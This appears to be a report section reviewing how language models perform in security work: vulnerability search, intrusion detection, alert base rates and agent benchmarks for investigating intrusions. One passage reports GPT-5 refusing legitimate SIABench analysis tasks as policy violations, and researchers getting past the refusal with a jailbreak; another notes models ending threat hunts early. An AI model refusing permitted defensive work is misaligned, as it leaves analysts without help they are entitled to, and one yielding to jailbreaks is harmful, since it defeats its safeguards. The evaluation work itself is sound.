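GPT-5.2 flagged 93% of the vulnerable functions in the paired test and 84% of the repaired ones. These rates make its verdict on a single function nearly worthless, but the model can still be useful as the first step of a search. Suppose a project has 10,000 functions, 20 of them vulnerable, and a model flags vulnerable and harmless functions at these rates. It flags 19 vulnerable functions and about 8,380 harmless ones, so about one alert in 440 is right. Now suppose a second step runs the flagged code, confirms half of the real flaws and wrongly confirms one in 1,000 of the flagged harmless functions. The final list has about 9 real flaws and 8 false ones, which makes it worth a maintainer's time even though the model judges individual functions no better than before.

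The function-level tests also require an answer for every item, while an agent searching a project can drop any finding it cannot support. The model may explain part of the difference, since the published paired tests do not include Mythos. No study has yet tested the same model on both a paired test and a project search whose findings maintainers checked, so it is unknown how much the model, the extra code and the ability to run tests each contribute.

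Discovery counts leave out the vulnerabilities a system missed. The Mythos report on curl in May listed HTTP/2 among the areas covered and recorded no memory-safety vulnerabilities. Four months later, OSS Scanner found the serious memory error in the HTTP/2 code. If the error was already there in May, Mythos missed it.

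## Detecting rare attacks in network traffic and logs

The hospital's analysts could investigate the odd domain only because it stood out in the proxy log. On a busy network, an intrusion detection system flags suspicious activity, usually with fixed rules or classifiers trained on tables of numbers. Researchers have also tried language models, which often score above 95% on standard test sets. But attacks are so rare in real data that more than 99% of such a detector's alarms can still be false.

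### Turning traffic into text

Network monitors usually summarise each connection as a flow, a row of numbers that gives its duration, its protocol and how much data went each way. To give a flow to a language model, researchers write it as names and values, such as `PROTOCOL=6 IN_PKTS=4 IN_BYTES=310`. Log lines are already text, so they need less preparation.

Researchers either prompt the model to judge whether text from network traffic or logs shows an attack, or first fine-tune it on thousands of labelled examples. *A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML* (Atif and Ali, 2026) summarises a 2024 comparison by Bui, Boffa and colleagues in which fine-tuning worked much better than prompting. In that study, fine-tuned BERT, a small language model from 2018, beat the best conventional classifier by five percentage points. Mistral-7B, a far larger model, did no better than BERT.

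Atif and Ali fine-tuned RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, and compared it with XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees and takes the numbers directly as input. They used two public datasets of simulated attacks, UNSW-NB15 from Australia and CSE-CIC-IDS2018 from Canada, and drew 50,000 attack flows and 50,000 harmless ones from each.

### The same detector on another network

The table gives F1 scores. In the first two rows, the detectors were trained on 70% of the flows from one network and tested on the rest.

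| Training network | Test network | XGBoost | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australian | Australian | 0.997 | 0.994 |
| Canadian | Canadian | 0.978 | 0.975 |
| Australian | Canadian | 0.812 | 0.658 |
| Canadian | Australian | 0.073 | 0.060 |

XGBoost and RoBERTa perform almost equally when tested on the network they were trained on. After training on an Australian network, both detected 87% of the attacks on a Canadian one, but XGBoost also flagged 27% of the harmless flows and RoBERTa flagged 78%. RoBERTa's F1 score of 0.658 was slightly lower than the 0.667 that flagging every flow would have scored.

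When trained on the Canadian data and tested on the Australian data, both detectors missed at least 96% of the attacks. Atif and Ali suggest that the detectors learned to rely on high traffic volume because many of the Canadian attacks were floods of traffic, and that this helped little against the quieter break-ins in the Australian data. They did not record results for each type of attack, so this explanation is untested.

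XGBoost's lead on the Canadian network is less certain than it looks, because of how Atif and Ali chose the features. They first removed time-to-live (TTL), a counter that starts at a value set by the sender's operating system and drops by one at each step through the network. In the Australian data, attacks and harmless traffic came from different machines, so a detector could recognise an attack by its TTL without learning anything about attacks. The researchers then removed further suspicious features in two steps and tested XGBoost after each.

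| Features removed | F1, Australian network | F1, Canadian network |
|---|---|---|
| TTL | 0.997 | 0.049 |
| TTL and packet lengths | 0.997 | 0.028 |
| These and three TCP features | 0.997 | 0.812 |

The score on the familiar network did not reveal the problem. Atif and Ali kept the last feature set because it gave XGBoost the best result on the Canadian data, then used that result in the comparison. They made no such selection for RoBERTa and trained it only once. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that XGBoost transfers better than RoBERTa, though it is still good evidence that both detectors transfer badly.

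RoBERTa did better than XGBoost when Atif and Ali altered attack flows to resemble average harmless traffic. With the flows moved halfway to that average, RoBERTa's F1 was 0.94 and XGBoost's was 0.77. However, Atif and Ali edited only the numbers that describe the traffic, and a real attacker might be unable to produce such traffic and still carry out the attack.

Other detectors have the same trouble with unfamiliar data. When Bui, Boffa and colleagues split their data by time, so that the test set contained new attacks, BERT's accuracy fell from 98% to 79%. In *Assessing Generalisation Capability of Machine Learning Models for Intrusion Detection* (2026), a random forest, another conventional classifier based on decision trees, had an accuracy of 99.79% on one dataset but did much worse when it was trained on one dataset and tested on another.

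Some studies use "generalisation" for an easier test than detecting attacks on an unseen network. *BERTector* (2025) reports accuracies between 96% and 99.9% on three datasets for a fine-tuned BERT model, but the model had first trained on a mixture of datasets that apparently included these three. The result suggests that one model can cover several known networks, though a hospital would want to know how it performs on a network absent from its training data.

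All these detectors are small by current standards, and none of the studies tests a frontier model on individual flows. Speed is one obstacle to using larger models. RoBERTa processed roughly a hundred flows per second, compared with about a million for XGBoost. RoBERTa's speed is enough to check a day's alerts but not all the traffic on a large network.

### Faults in the CIC-IDS2017 family

Real traffic contains private information, and nobody can be sure which parts of it are attacks. Researchers therefore rely on simulated datasets, but Goldschmidt and Chudá (2025), in *Network Intrusion Datasets*, note that many of the newer ones remain largely unexamined. One of the most popular simulated datasets is CIC-IDS2017, which has about 2.8 million flows and is an older dataset related to the Canadian one above. Engelen, Rimmer and Joosen, in *Troubleshooting an Intrusion Detection Dataset*,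 found errors at nearly every stage of its construction.

The largest error comes from the program that divided the traffic into flows. A normal connection ends when each side has sent a closing signal, but the program stopped at the first signal and recorded any remaining packets as a new flow. These leftover flows, most of them two packets long, make up 25.9% of the dataset. Each has the same label as the connection it came from, so thousands of flows labeled as attacks contain only the end of a connection.

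The dataset's makers labelled flows by address and time. They counted every flow between the attacker's machine and the victim's during the attack period as an attack, even if the connection was empty. In two classes of web attack, most flows contain no data from the attacker. In other cases the program swapped the sender and the receiver, so an attack could be labelled harmless.

One of the simulated attacks, DoS Hulk, did not work. The tool is supposed to exhaust a web server by keeping connections open for about two minutes, but the version used here asked the server to close them. The published files also include addresses and times, which a classifier could use to recognise the attacker's machine or the hour of the attack.

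Engelen and colleagues rebuilt or relabelled more than 20% of the flows. Their classifier then scored higher than any classifier previously reported on this data, so the errors had been lowering scores. The attacks are still simulated, so the improvement does not show that the classifier would catch real attackers.

Among later papers, *Errors in the CICIDS2017 dataset* describes further faults in the labels and in how the traffic was recorded, and *Error Prevalence in NIDS datasets* (Liu, Engelen and colleagues, 2022) also examines CSE-CIC-IDS2018, which has the leftover flows too. Atif and Ali used a version of CSE-CIC-IDS2018 rebuilt from the raw packets. This may have removed the leftover flows, but the simulated attacks are the same.

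Even with correct labels, the data would still be repetitive. An attack tool may send nearly the same request thousands of times in a few minutes. A random split puts some of the resulting flows in the training data and others in the test data, just as it separates near-identical functions in vulnerability datasets. It can also separate a connection from its leftover packets. *Enhancing Trust in NIDS* (Flood, 2025) lists highly repetitive data among the signs of a badly designed dataset and finds that common intrusion datasets are less complex than even simple benchmarks in other fields. Keeping each attack on one side of the split would make the test harder and more informative.

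### Judging the stage of an attack from logs

A single log can show a suspected attack without showing whether it succeeded. Suppose a web server logs a request containing the command `cat /etc/passwd`, which prints a list of user accounts, along with a code that means the server accepted the request. The server may still have ignored the command. A second log might show that the command ran, and the network traffic might show the list leaving the server.

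In *SecLog-Bench*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can combine evidence from application logs, system logs and network traffic. They ran 29 simulated attack scenarios and selected 216 short extracts from the resulting data. For each extract, a model had to decide whether the evidence showed preparation for the attack, its execution or a result of it, or was insufficient to tell. Each of the four answers was correct for 54 extracts, so random guessing would score 25%.

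| Model | Correct stage | Correct answers with reliable reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 44% | 42% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 38% | 65% |
| GPT-5.4 | 33% | 82% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24% | 38% |

For the second column of figures, two other language models checked each claim in a model's explanation against the logs, and fixed rules turned their ratings into a verdict. In one case, Claude correctly answered "execution" but treated new processes on the server as proof that the attacker's commands had run, although no such commands appeared in the extract. An analyst who relied on that explanation could report a compromise that the evidence didn't establish.

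All eight models in the study named a stage for at least half of the extracts where the right answer was "insufficient evidence". Even DeepSeek-R1, the best model at recognising results, missed 54% of successful attacks.

Accuracy also depends on how the evidence is presented. On 96 of the extracts, GPT-5.4 got 27% right from the raw records, 29% from a shortened list, and 50% when the shortened records were arranged to show how they were connected. It scored only 33% on the full set with the connected version, so the 96 extracts were probably easier than the rest. The comparison is still fair because all three formats were tested on the same extracts.

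Some of the models' errors may be due to evidence lost when the records were shortened. Two people agreed on 92% of the labels before discussing the others, but they worked from fuller records than the models received.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that SecLog-Bench cannot measure how often a model would raise a false alarm, because every extract comes from an attack. Analysts could use such a test to choose a model for examining a known incident, but to judge a model as a detector they would also need to test it on harmless logs.

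### Calculating precision when attacks are rare

Precision depends on recall, the false positive rate and the base rate. Let N be the number of alerts, b the base rate, r recall and f the false positive rate. There are N × b real attacks, and the detector flags a share r of them. There are N × (1 − b) harmless alerts, and it flags a share f of those:

- true alarms = N × b × r
- false alarms = N × (1 − b) × f

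Dividing the true alarms by all alarms gives the precision, and N cancels out:

precision = b × r / (b × r + (1 − b) × f)

Suppose a SOC runs a detector with 95% recall and a 1% false positive rate on one million alerts, 100 of which come from real attacks. The second column shows the same detector's results on a balanced test of the same size.

| | Real base rate | Balanced test |
|---|---|---|
| Real attacks | 100 | 500,000 |
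| Harmless alerts | 999,900 | 500,000 |
| True alarms | 95 | 475,000 |
| False alarms | 9,999 | 5,000 |
| Precision | 0.94% | 99% |

The detector is equally good in both columns. In the first column, an analyst would open about 106 alarms for each real attack found. Improving recall would hardly help, since a detector that caught all 100 attacks would still have a precision of only 0.99%.

To reach 50% precision, the detector must raise no more false alarms than true ones. Setting the two equal gives the highest false positive rate it can have:

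f = b × r / (1 − b) = 95 / 999,900 ≈ 0.0095%

That is about one false alarm per 10,500 harmless alerts, or roughly a hundredth of the original rate. For 90% precision, the rate would have to be about one in 95,000.

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) argues that when attacks are rare, even a low false positive rate can make most alarms false. Its example is a small office whose computers produce a million log records a day, 20 of them from two intrusions. Even a detector that flagged all 20 would need a false positive rate of about one in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. The paper also cites studies of power stations and factories suggesting that most operators would stop trusting an alarm system if half its alarms were false.

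Most balanced tests are too small to establish such a low rate. Atif and Ali's test on the Australian network had 15,000 harmless flows. A detector with a false positive rate of 0.0095% would flag one or two of them on average. Even if a detector flagged none, its true rate could plausibly be as high as 0.02%, twice the limit for 50% precision.

Their detectors had much higher rates. The next table applies the recall and false positive rates from their balanced tests to one million alerts with 100 real attacks. "Other network" means the detector was trained on the Australian data and tested on the Canadian data.

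| Detector | Precision, balanced test | False alarms per million | Precision, 100 attacks per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost, same network | 99.4% | 5,700 | 1.7% |
| RoBERTa, same network | 99.2% | 8,100 | 1.2% |
| XGBoost, other network | 76% | 275,000 | 0.03% |
| RoBERTa, other network | 53% | 776,000 | 0.01% |

On the other network, an alert that RoBERTa flagged would be barely more likely to be a real attack than one picked at random. These figures are only a guide, because the tests used ordinary flows rather than alerts. Harmless alerts have already triggered a rule for suspicious traffic, so a detector would probably mistake them for attacks more often.

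### How rare attacks are in a real SOC

The figure of 100 attacks per million is close to the best available measurement. In the 2024 conference paper *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues sorted 14.4 million alerts by cause. The alerts came from the SOC of the National Center for Supercomputing Applications (NCSA) in Illinois and ran from December 2020 to July 2022. The researchers compared them with the SOC's own reports on successful attacks.

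| Cause | Alerts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks | 1,114 | 0.01% |
| Failed attempts | 3,948,645 | 27% |
| Benign triggers | 7,057,012 | 49% |
| Unknown | 3,422,763 | 24% |

A benign trigger is an alert that correctly matches a rule but has a legitimate explanation. Many benign triggers at NCSA came from security companies that the centre had hired to test its defences. A model that receives only the traffic cannot determine whether the centre authorised a scan. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic found in *99% False Positives* that SOC staff attribute most of their false alarms to benign triggers.

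The base rate of 0.01% is far below the 2% in the hospital example and the 20% of relevant articles in Microsoft's triage test. It is also uncertain. The unknown alerts may include attacks that nobody noticed, which would make the true rate higher. But 1,101 of the 1,114 attack alerts came from a single break-in through a database account without a password. The other two successful attacks together produced 13 alerts, or about one in every 1.1 million alerts.

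NCSA received about 25,000 alerts a day in this period. A detector with a 1% false positive rate would give its team of nine around 250 false alarms a day. The three attacks each lasted one day, so as far as the SOC knows, every alarm on the other 575 days would have been false.

Precision is much higher if failed attempts count as attacks, as they do in many test sets. The base rate at NCSA would then be about 27%, and the detector with 95% recall and a 1% false positive rate would have a precision of 97%. But most of its alarms would be about scans and password guessing, much of which the centre already blocked automatically. A buyer who sees a high precision figure should therefore ask what the test counted as an attack.

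A model that reads only alerts can also miss attacks, even if it has 100% recall on its test. Between 2018 and 2022, NCSA had 11 successful attacks, and the network alerts failed to reveal four of them, which were reported by users or other sources. In the database break-in, the first alert came only after the attacker was inside, when the compromised server began scanning other computers.

### Grouping alerts and filtering twice

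A SOC might not ask a model to judge a million separate alerts. It could group related alerts first, or use the model only on alerts that another detector had already flagged. Either step could raise the base rate of attacks among the cases the model judges.

Grouping does not automatically raise the base rate, because it combines attack alerts as well as harmless ones. In Axelsson's example, combining records in groups of ten turns 20 intrusive records in a million into two intrusive groups in 100,000, so the base rate stays the same. At NCSA, perfect grouping would reduce the 1,114 attack alerts to three incidents. The base rate would rise only if all 14.4 million alerts were combined into fewer than about 39,000 groups, or 67 a day.

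Even at that point, grouping would save a lot of work. With a 1% false positive rate, the SOC would have about 390 false alarms over the whole period instead of 144,000, although precision would still be below 1%. Grouping may also make attacks easier to recognise. Yang and colleagues gave each computer a daily score for how unusual its combination of alerts was, and all three attacks stood out. However, three attacks are too few to show how well this would work elsewhere.

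Grouping alerts can also discard evidence. NCSA's monitoring software combined many scanning alerts from one attacker into a single record and left out the list of targets. Yang and colleagues had to recover the targets from separate connection logs, which the centre keeps for only two years.

A second detector can help much more if its mistakes are independent of the first's. In the worked example, the first detector passes on 95 real attacks and 9,999 false alarms. An independent second detector with the same error rates would keep 90 of the attacks and 100 of the false alarms, for a precision of 47%.

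But the two detectors are unlikely to be independent. For example, both may mistake a large nightly backup to an unfamiliar address for data theft. If the second detector also flagged half of the first one's false alarms, about 5,000 would remain and precision would be 1.8%. It is therefore more useful to measure the second detector's false positive rate on the first one's alerts, where it may be far higher than on ordinary traffic.

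The base rate of 0.01% at NCSA already reflects one round of filtering, since each alert came from traffic that matched a rule. Further filtering there would have helped less than the calculation above suggests. The centre's automatic blocking handled 45% of the alerts. Even if none of those were attack alerts, the base rate among the rest was only 0.014%. Removing every alert that Yang and colleagues identified as a failed attempt or benign trigger would raise the base rate to 0.033%, and the detector from the worked example would then have a precision of about 3%.

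*Ruling the Unruly* (2025) discusses the criticism that such filters are "end of pipe" solutions, which deal with poor alerts after the rules have produced them. A SOC could instead make its rules more specific, so that fewer harmless events trigger an alert. It can also give a model more evidence about each lead, as in *APTInvestBench* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), where agents investigate attacks using logs with fewer than 0.07% of records from the attacker.

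## Investigating an intrusion with and without guidance

After a detector flags the odd domain, someone at the hospital still has to find out which machines contacted it, how the attacker got in and what happened next. Several benchmarks test whether an agent can do this by searching logs. They differ most in what they give the agent at the start, which may be a precise question, an alert that could be false, or almost nothing. *Benchmarking LLM-Assisted Blue Teaming via Standardized Threat Hunting* (2025) is at the guided extreme. It divides threat hunting into 30 tasks and gives the agent a standard workflow to follow. The paper acknowledges that strict procedures can make an agent less flexible when a threat is new.

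### Set questions over 57 log tables

In *ExCyTIn-Bench*, Wu, Velazco and colleagues (2026) simulated eight attacks on Alpine Ski House, a fictional company that Microsoft uses to demonstrate security products. Each attack imitates a real one, such as a ransomware campaign from 2021. The logs fill 57 database tables and cover sign-ins, emails and devices, among other things. The agent queries these tables to answer questions.

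The questions come from a graph of each attack, which connects every alert to the accounts, machines and addresses that appear in it. For each question, the researchers picked two alerts, and a language model wrote a question that describes one and asks for a detail connected to the other. For the hospital attack, a question might describe the odd domain and ask which server the attacker later logged in to. The agent would have to trace the domain to a laptop, the laptop to a stolen account, and the account to the server.

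A right answer earns 1 point. A wrong answer can still earn credit for naming earlier steps on the path. The step just before the answer is worth 0.4, and each earlier step is worth 0.4 times the one after it. An agent that named the laptop and the account but the wrong server would get 0.4 + 0.16 = 0.56.

| Model | Average reward on 589 questions |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.606 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.582 |
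| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.487 |
| o3 | 0.456 |
| GPT-4o | 0.293 |

Claude Opus 4.5's reward of 0.606 includes partial credit, so it does not mean that the model answered 61% of the questions correctly. An agent that never reached the answer but always named three earlier steps would average 0.624. Scores also vary a lot between attacks. Claude Opus 4.5 got 0.825 on a case of email fraud and 0.491 on an intrusion that an attacker directed by hand.

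The questions cover only the parts of an attack that had already triggered an alert, because the graph contains nothing else. The test therefore does not show whether an agent would discover a step that the company's security products had missed.

### From a threat report to a detection rule

*CTI-REALM* (Chakraborty, Ho and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on a task that combines reading reports with searching logs. The agent receives a detection objective and searches a collection of threat reports for a relevant one. It then explores the log tables and returns a Sigma rule, a working database query and the records the query finds. The logs come from emulated attacks on Linux computers, cloud platforms and Microsoft's service for running applications in containers.

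Of the 16 models, Claude Opus 4.6 earned the highest reward, 0.637. Claude Opus 4.5 came second with 0.624, and OpenAI's GPT-5 models were next. The reward combines the quality of the final detection with credit for good decisions along the way, so it is not the share of attacks the rules caught.

In one further experiment, the researchers removed the tools for finding threat reports but left the instructions unchanged, and the agents did significantly worse. In another, giving smaller models prepared background notes closed a third of the gap to larger models. A security team could write such notes about its own network, so a small model's low score may understate how useful it could be to that team.

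### Questions that give less away

A question can reveal part of its answer. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel*, Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce this problem in their benchmark, SIABench. They took 25 incidents with 229 questions from websites that train junior analysts. The agent examines the original evidence, such as recorded network traffic or a copy of a computer's memory, with the command-line tools that analysts use.

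In one original question, the agent had to identify the IP address responsible for a port scan, a search for open services on a network. In the new version, it must decide whether there is any evidence of a port scan and, if so, identify the address it came from. This is closer to real work, though the question still directs the agent to look for a port scan. Because all 25 incidents are real attacks, the agent can also guess "yes" with little risk of being wrong.

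| Model | Average share of questions right | Incidents with every question right |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81.7% | 8 of 25 |
| GPT-5 | 80.7% | 5 of 25 |
| GPT-4o | 57.9% | 3 of 25 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 23.3% | 0 of 25 |

Each incident has about nine questions, so a model that answers four in five correctly will usually make at least one mistake per incident. Some mistakes cause others. For example, an agent that fails to extract a malicious PDF from the network traffic cannot answer the later questions about that PDF.

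Older models often abandoned questions. GPT-4o abandoned 26% of the questions, while GPT-5 abandoned fewer than 1% and answered 15% wrongly. A wrong answer can do more harm than an abandoned question, because the analyst may not notice that it is wrong.

The agent normally gets one question at a time. When Jajodia and colleagues gave GPT-5 all the questions about an incident at once, its score fell from 88% to 75% on network evidence and from 76% to 62% on memory evidence. Part of the normal score therefore depends on someone dividing the investigation into steps.

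GPT-5 also rejected some of the tasks as violations of its usage policy. The researchers got around this with a jailbreak, a prompt designed to bypass a model's safety rules. A hospital's security team could hardly rely on jailbreaks, so GPT-5's published score may be higher than the one the hospital would get.

### Alerts that may be false

SIABench has a separate set of 135 alerts, 55 from attacks and 80 false alarms. The agent receives each alert with some of the surrounding traffic and decides whether it is a real attack or a false alarm. Jajodia and colleagues report strong results, but the set is small. One of its two sources, CIC-IDS2017, supplies only five real attacks, so missing one lowers recall on that part by 20 percentage points. The answer key also relies on the CIC-IDS2017 labels, in which Engelen and colleagues found many errors.

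Amazon Web Services (AWS) ran a larger test of its own agent. In *SIR-Bench*, Begimher, Leo and colleagues (2026) took 129 patterns from the company's records of past incidents, created variations and replayed them in test cloud accounts. The harmless cases include alerts about files that a customer made public on purpose. The counts below are derived from the published results.

| | Agent reports an attack | Agent dismisses it | Total |
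|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | 461 | 14 | 475 |
| Harmless | 85 | 234 | 319 |

The agent caught 97.1% of the attacks and dismissed 73.4% of the harmless cases, which leaves a false positive rate of about 27%. At the 2% base rate in the hospital's example, only about 7% of its alarms would be real. AWS compares the agent with experienced analysts, who typically catch 85–90% of attacks and dismiss 70–80% of false alarms. The analysts' figures come from general records of SOC work, so the analysts did not judge the same cases.

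Begimher and colleagues combine the two rates in one score that gives much more weight to catching attacks. If d is the share of attacks caught and r the share of harmless cases dismissed, the reported scores match this formula:

score = 10 × d × r / (d + 9 × r)

The agent scores 0.94 and the analysts about 0.86. But an agent that caught every attack and flagged half of the harmless cases would score 0.91. A SOC with few analysts should therefore look separately at the share of attacks an agent catches and the share of harmless cases it flags.

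The study also measured how many facts the agent found that were not in the alert. For example, if an alert reports a stolen password, the agent might find which files the thief opened with it. According to the paper, the agent found 41.9% of such facts in the attack cases. This average cannot be right, because the agent also found 41.9% in the best of the four attack types, and only 18.0% to 35.7% in the others. Weighted by the number of cases, the average is about 34%. The results by attack type also imply about 100 false alarms instead of 85.

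The agent found the fewest new facts in cases where a malicious file ran on a machine. Its main evidence was CloudTrail, AWS's log of actions in a cloud account, which does not record what programs do inside a machine. No agent could have found that activity in those logs, so a low score in these cases partly reflects gaps in the logs.

### Available, acquired and cited evidence

*APTInvestBench* separates evidence that the logs lack from evidence that the agent overlooks. Wang and colleagues used published reports to reconstruct 56 attacks by advanced persistent threats (APTs), skilled groups that often stay in a network for a long time. They generated 16.4 million log records, nearly all of ordinary activity. An agent starts with three leads, one from the attack and two harmless, and isn't told which is which. It runs a supplied query for each lead and then chooses its own searches. Its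 report lists the attacker's actions and cites the log records that support each one.

In one case, the attacker placed a file called `error2.aspx` on a web server. A log record shows the file's creation but identifies the program that created it only by a number. Another record connects the number to `w3wp.exe`, part of Microsoft's web server software. The agent needs both records to establish which program wrote the file. With full logs, 70% of the actions that can be established require at least two records, and many can be established in more than one way. Wang and colleagues accept any sufficient combination, and they check for one at three points:

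- **Available:** the logs contain enough records to establish the action.
- **Acquired:** the agent's queries returned enough of those records.
- **Cited:** the report's list of attacker actions cites enough of them.

The acquired and cited rates are shares of the available actions, so an agent is not penalized for missing evidence that was never in the logs. The main results cover only ten of the 56 attacks because running long investigations with many models is expensive. With full logs, the model comparison covers 61 available actions. The supplied queries alone returned enough evidence for 10 of them (16.4%). GPT-6 Astra acquired enough for 49 (80.3%), but its reports cited enough for only 31 (51%).

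The next table covers all seven logging conditions together.

| Model | Acquired | Cited |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 75.5% | 48.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 70.1% | 42.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 41.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 46.8% | 30.2% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 45.7% | 30.6% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 18.3% | 4.3% |
| Average of all eleven | 44.3% | 25.0% |

The average depends heavily on which models the researchers included. Four older MiniMax models cited enough evidence for fewer than 10% of the actions, while the five GPT models, on average, acquired enough evidence for 61% and cited enough for 38%. GPT-6 Astra stays ahead of MiniMax-M3 whichever attack is left out, but leaving one out can reverse the order of DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiniMax-M3.

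The program that runs the model also affects the results. With full logs, MiniMax-M3 cited enough evidence for 27% of the actions when run in Claude Code and 52% when run in Ref-ReAct, another agent program.

If a model acquires a record but does not cite it in its report, the analyst may have to repeat the search to confirm what happened. But "acquired" means only that the record's identifier appeared in a query result, so the model may not have read or understood the record. A report can also cite the right record for an action and still describe the action wrongly. The main scores count omissions but do not penalise false accusations.

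### A steady average that hid large changes

Organisations keep different logs, so Wang and colleagues repeated the investigations under seven conditions. In three, the agents had full logs, only records from the computers themselves, or only records from the network. In another three, the researchers shortened how long logs were kept, removed about half of the groups of related network events, or deleted the evidence of one action, as an attacker might. In the last, a control, they removed only harmless background records.

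An agent can establish only the actions that the available logs support. Full logs are enough to establish 73 of 75 actions, while records from the computers alone are enough for 64 and records from the network alone are enough for 28. A hospital that kept little more than its proxy log would probably face a limit similar to the one for network records, whichever model it bought.

Removing the network's own records barely changed the average citation rate for the 41 actions that remained available in both conditions. The comparison covers 451 results across eleven models.

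| | Cited with computer records only | Not cited with computer records only | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cited with full logs | 80 | 44 | 124 |
| Not cited with full logs | 37 | 290 | 327 |
| Total | 117 | 334 | 451 |

The rate fell only 1.6 points, from 124 of 451 (27.5%) to 117 of 451 (25.9%), because new successes offset most of the losses. The reports no longer supported 44 of the 124 actions they had supported with full logs (35.5%), but the agents also documented 37 actions they had previously missed. In 32 of the 44 losses, the agent's queries did not return enough evidence. In the other 12, the queries returned enough evidence, but the report did not cite it.

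GPT-5.6 Luna's total rose from 10 to 18 of the 41 actions, but the model kept only 5 of the original 10. Such changes matter to a team cleaning up after an attack. If the new report explains how the attacker stole a password but omits the program left behind on a server, the server is no safer.

Much of the 35.5% may reflect ordinary variation between runs rather than the effect of logging, because an agent can take a different route each time it investigates. In the control, which kept the evidence for the attacker's actions in place, the reports still lost 21 of the 81 actions they had supported with full logs, or 26%. The control covers fewer attacks, so the two rates are not strictly comparable. Repeating the investigation several times with identical logs would show how much the results vary.

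Even so, agents do not reliably find evidence that is still available. Wang and colleagues separately examined 32 actions whose supporting records were identical whether agents had full logs or computer records only. MiniMax-M3 retrieved enough evidence for 62.5% of these actions with full logs and 40.6% with computer records only, while all five GPT models did better with fewer logs. In one run involving `error2.aspx`, an agent queried a web log that was no longer available and never retrieved the records that would have shown which program created the file.

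### Hunting without a question

The *Cyber Defense Benchmark* gives the agent no questions or leads. The agent receives a database of 75,000 to 135,000 Windows log records and has to flag the exact time of each malicious event. The records come from 106 real attack procedures that other researchers recorded. A simulator combines these into longer campaigns, shifts the times and disguises the names. Black Hat MEA's *Why AI isn’t ready to replace cybersecurity jobs* adds that the agent may run 50 queries and gets a threat briefing, so it has some general guidance.

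In the April 2026 paper, Claude Opus 4.6 did best of five models, correctly flagging 3.8% of the malicious events on average. No run by any model found them all. In a wider comparison of eleven models, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 4.5% and GPT-5 scored 2.2%. Claude Opus 4.6 was again the best, ahead of the newer Claude Opus 4.7, according to MSSP Alert's *New Simbian Benchmark Shows Cyber Defense Limits of AI Models*.

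These percentages are less alarming than they seem because a defender rarely needs to find every malicious record. One attack tool can leave hundreds of records, and a single one may be enough to start an investigation. The team then needs to know which machines and accounts the attacker used. Suppose a tool leaves 200 records on one of the hospital's servers and an agent flags eight. The agent has found only 4% of the records, but the analysts now know which server to examine.

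This difference may be visible in the benchmark's results. Claude Opus 4.6 found only 4.5% of events but had a coverage score of 0.46, averaged across ATT&CK tactics. It probably found some trace of many attack methods while missing most of the records they left. Finding events from a tactic with very few records could also raise the coverage score without much effect on the total.

To pass, a model must reach at least 50% recall on every tactic, the paper's stated minimum for deployment without supervision. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 50% on 5 of 13 tactics, and the other four models in the paper reached it on none. Requiring this recall on every tactic is too strict, since a team can stop an attack after detecting only one of its stages. The standard is also too lenient about false alarms, which it doesn't limit, so an agent could pass by flagging every record.

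The answer key comes from Sigma rules. A program that ran those rules would find every event in the key, so a SOC that already used them would not need a language model for this task. Threat hunting is supposed to find attacks that the rules miss, but a key based only on the rules would give an agent no credit for finding one. If a rule matched harmless activity, the key would also include an event that an agent was right to ignore.

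Other ways of making an answer key have problems too. *Know the Normal, Track the Attack* (2026) corrects labels in existing investigation datasets, adding several attack periods that the labels had missed and deleting one that contained no attack. *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (2026) found that the official attack times in one public dataset often differed from the logs by a few seconds. Requiring an exact match to the official times would mark correct answers wrong. Rules that match the log records avoid this particular error.

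Faults in the key only partly explain the results. Black Hat MEA reports that some models stopped before using their 50 queries because they treated the job as complete. In a real hunt, the attacker would still be in the network. Simbian, which built the benchmark, argues that a model needs additional software to keep it investigating. Simbian sells AI agents for this work, so it has a commercial interest in showing that models alone are not enough.

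### Comparing the tests

| Test | What the agent starts with | Best result | What the result counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExCyTIn-Bench | A question and details of an alert | Claude Opus 4.5, 0.606 | Right answers, with credit for earlier steps |
| CTI-REALM | An objective and threat reports | Claude Opus 4.6, 0.637 | Detection results and the steps taken |
| SIABench | A series of questions | Claude Sonnet 4.5, 81.7% | Right answers, averaged over incidents |
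| SIR-Bench | One alert | AWS's agent, 97.1% and 73.4% | Attacks caught and harmless cases dismissed |
| APTInvestBench | Three unverified leads | GPT-6 Astra, 48.2% | Available actions with enough cited evidence |
| Cyber Defense Benchmark | A general briefing | Claude Opus 4.6, 3.8% | Malicious events flagged |

The sharp fall in scores towards the bottom of the table does not measure how much guidance helps, because the tests also differ in their evidence and in what a correct answer requires. GPT-5 got 80.7% on SIABench and found 2.2% of the events in the unguided hunt, but a SIABench answer may be a single address, while the hunt requires hundreds of exact times. To measure the effect of guidance, researchers would have to give the same agent the same logs and scoring rule, once with a question and once without. SIABench comes closest. It compared questions asked singly and together,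 and GPT-5's scores fell by 11 to 15 points, but the agent had the questions in both cases.

Comparisons between models in the same test are safer if the models had the same tools and limits. These comparisons show clear progress in guided work. On ExCyTIn-Bench, for example, GPT-5.1 earns twice the reward of GPT-4o. GPT-6 Astra, the newest model in any of these results, appears only in APTInvestBench. The unguided results date from April 2026, so they do not show how GPT-6 Astra or later models would do without guidance.

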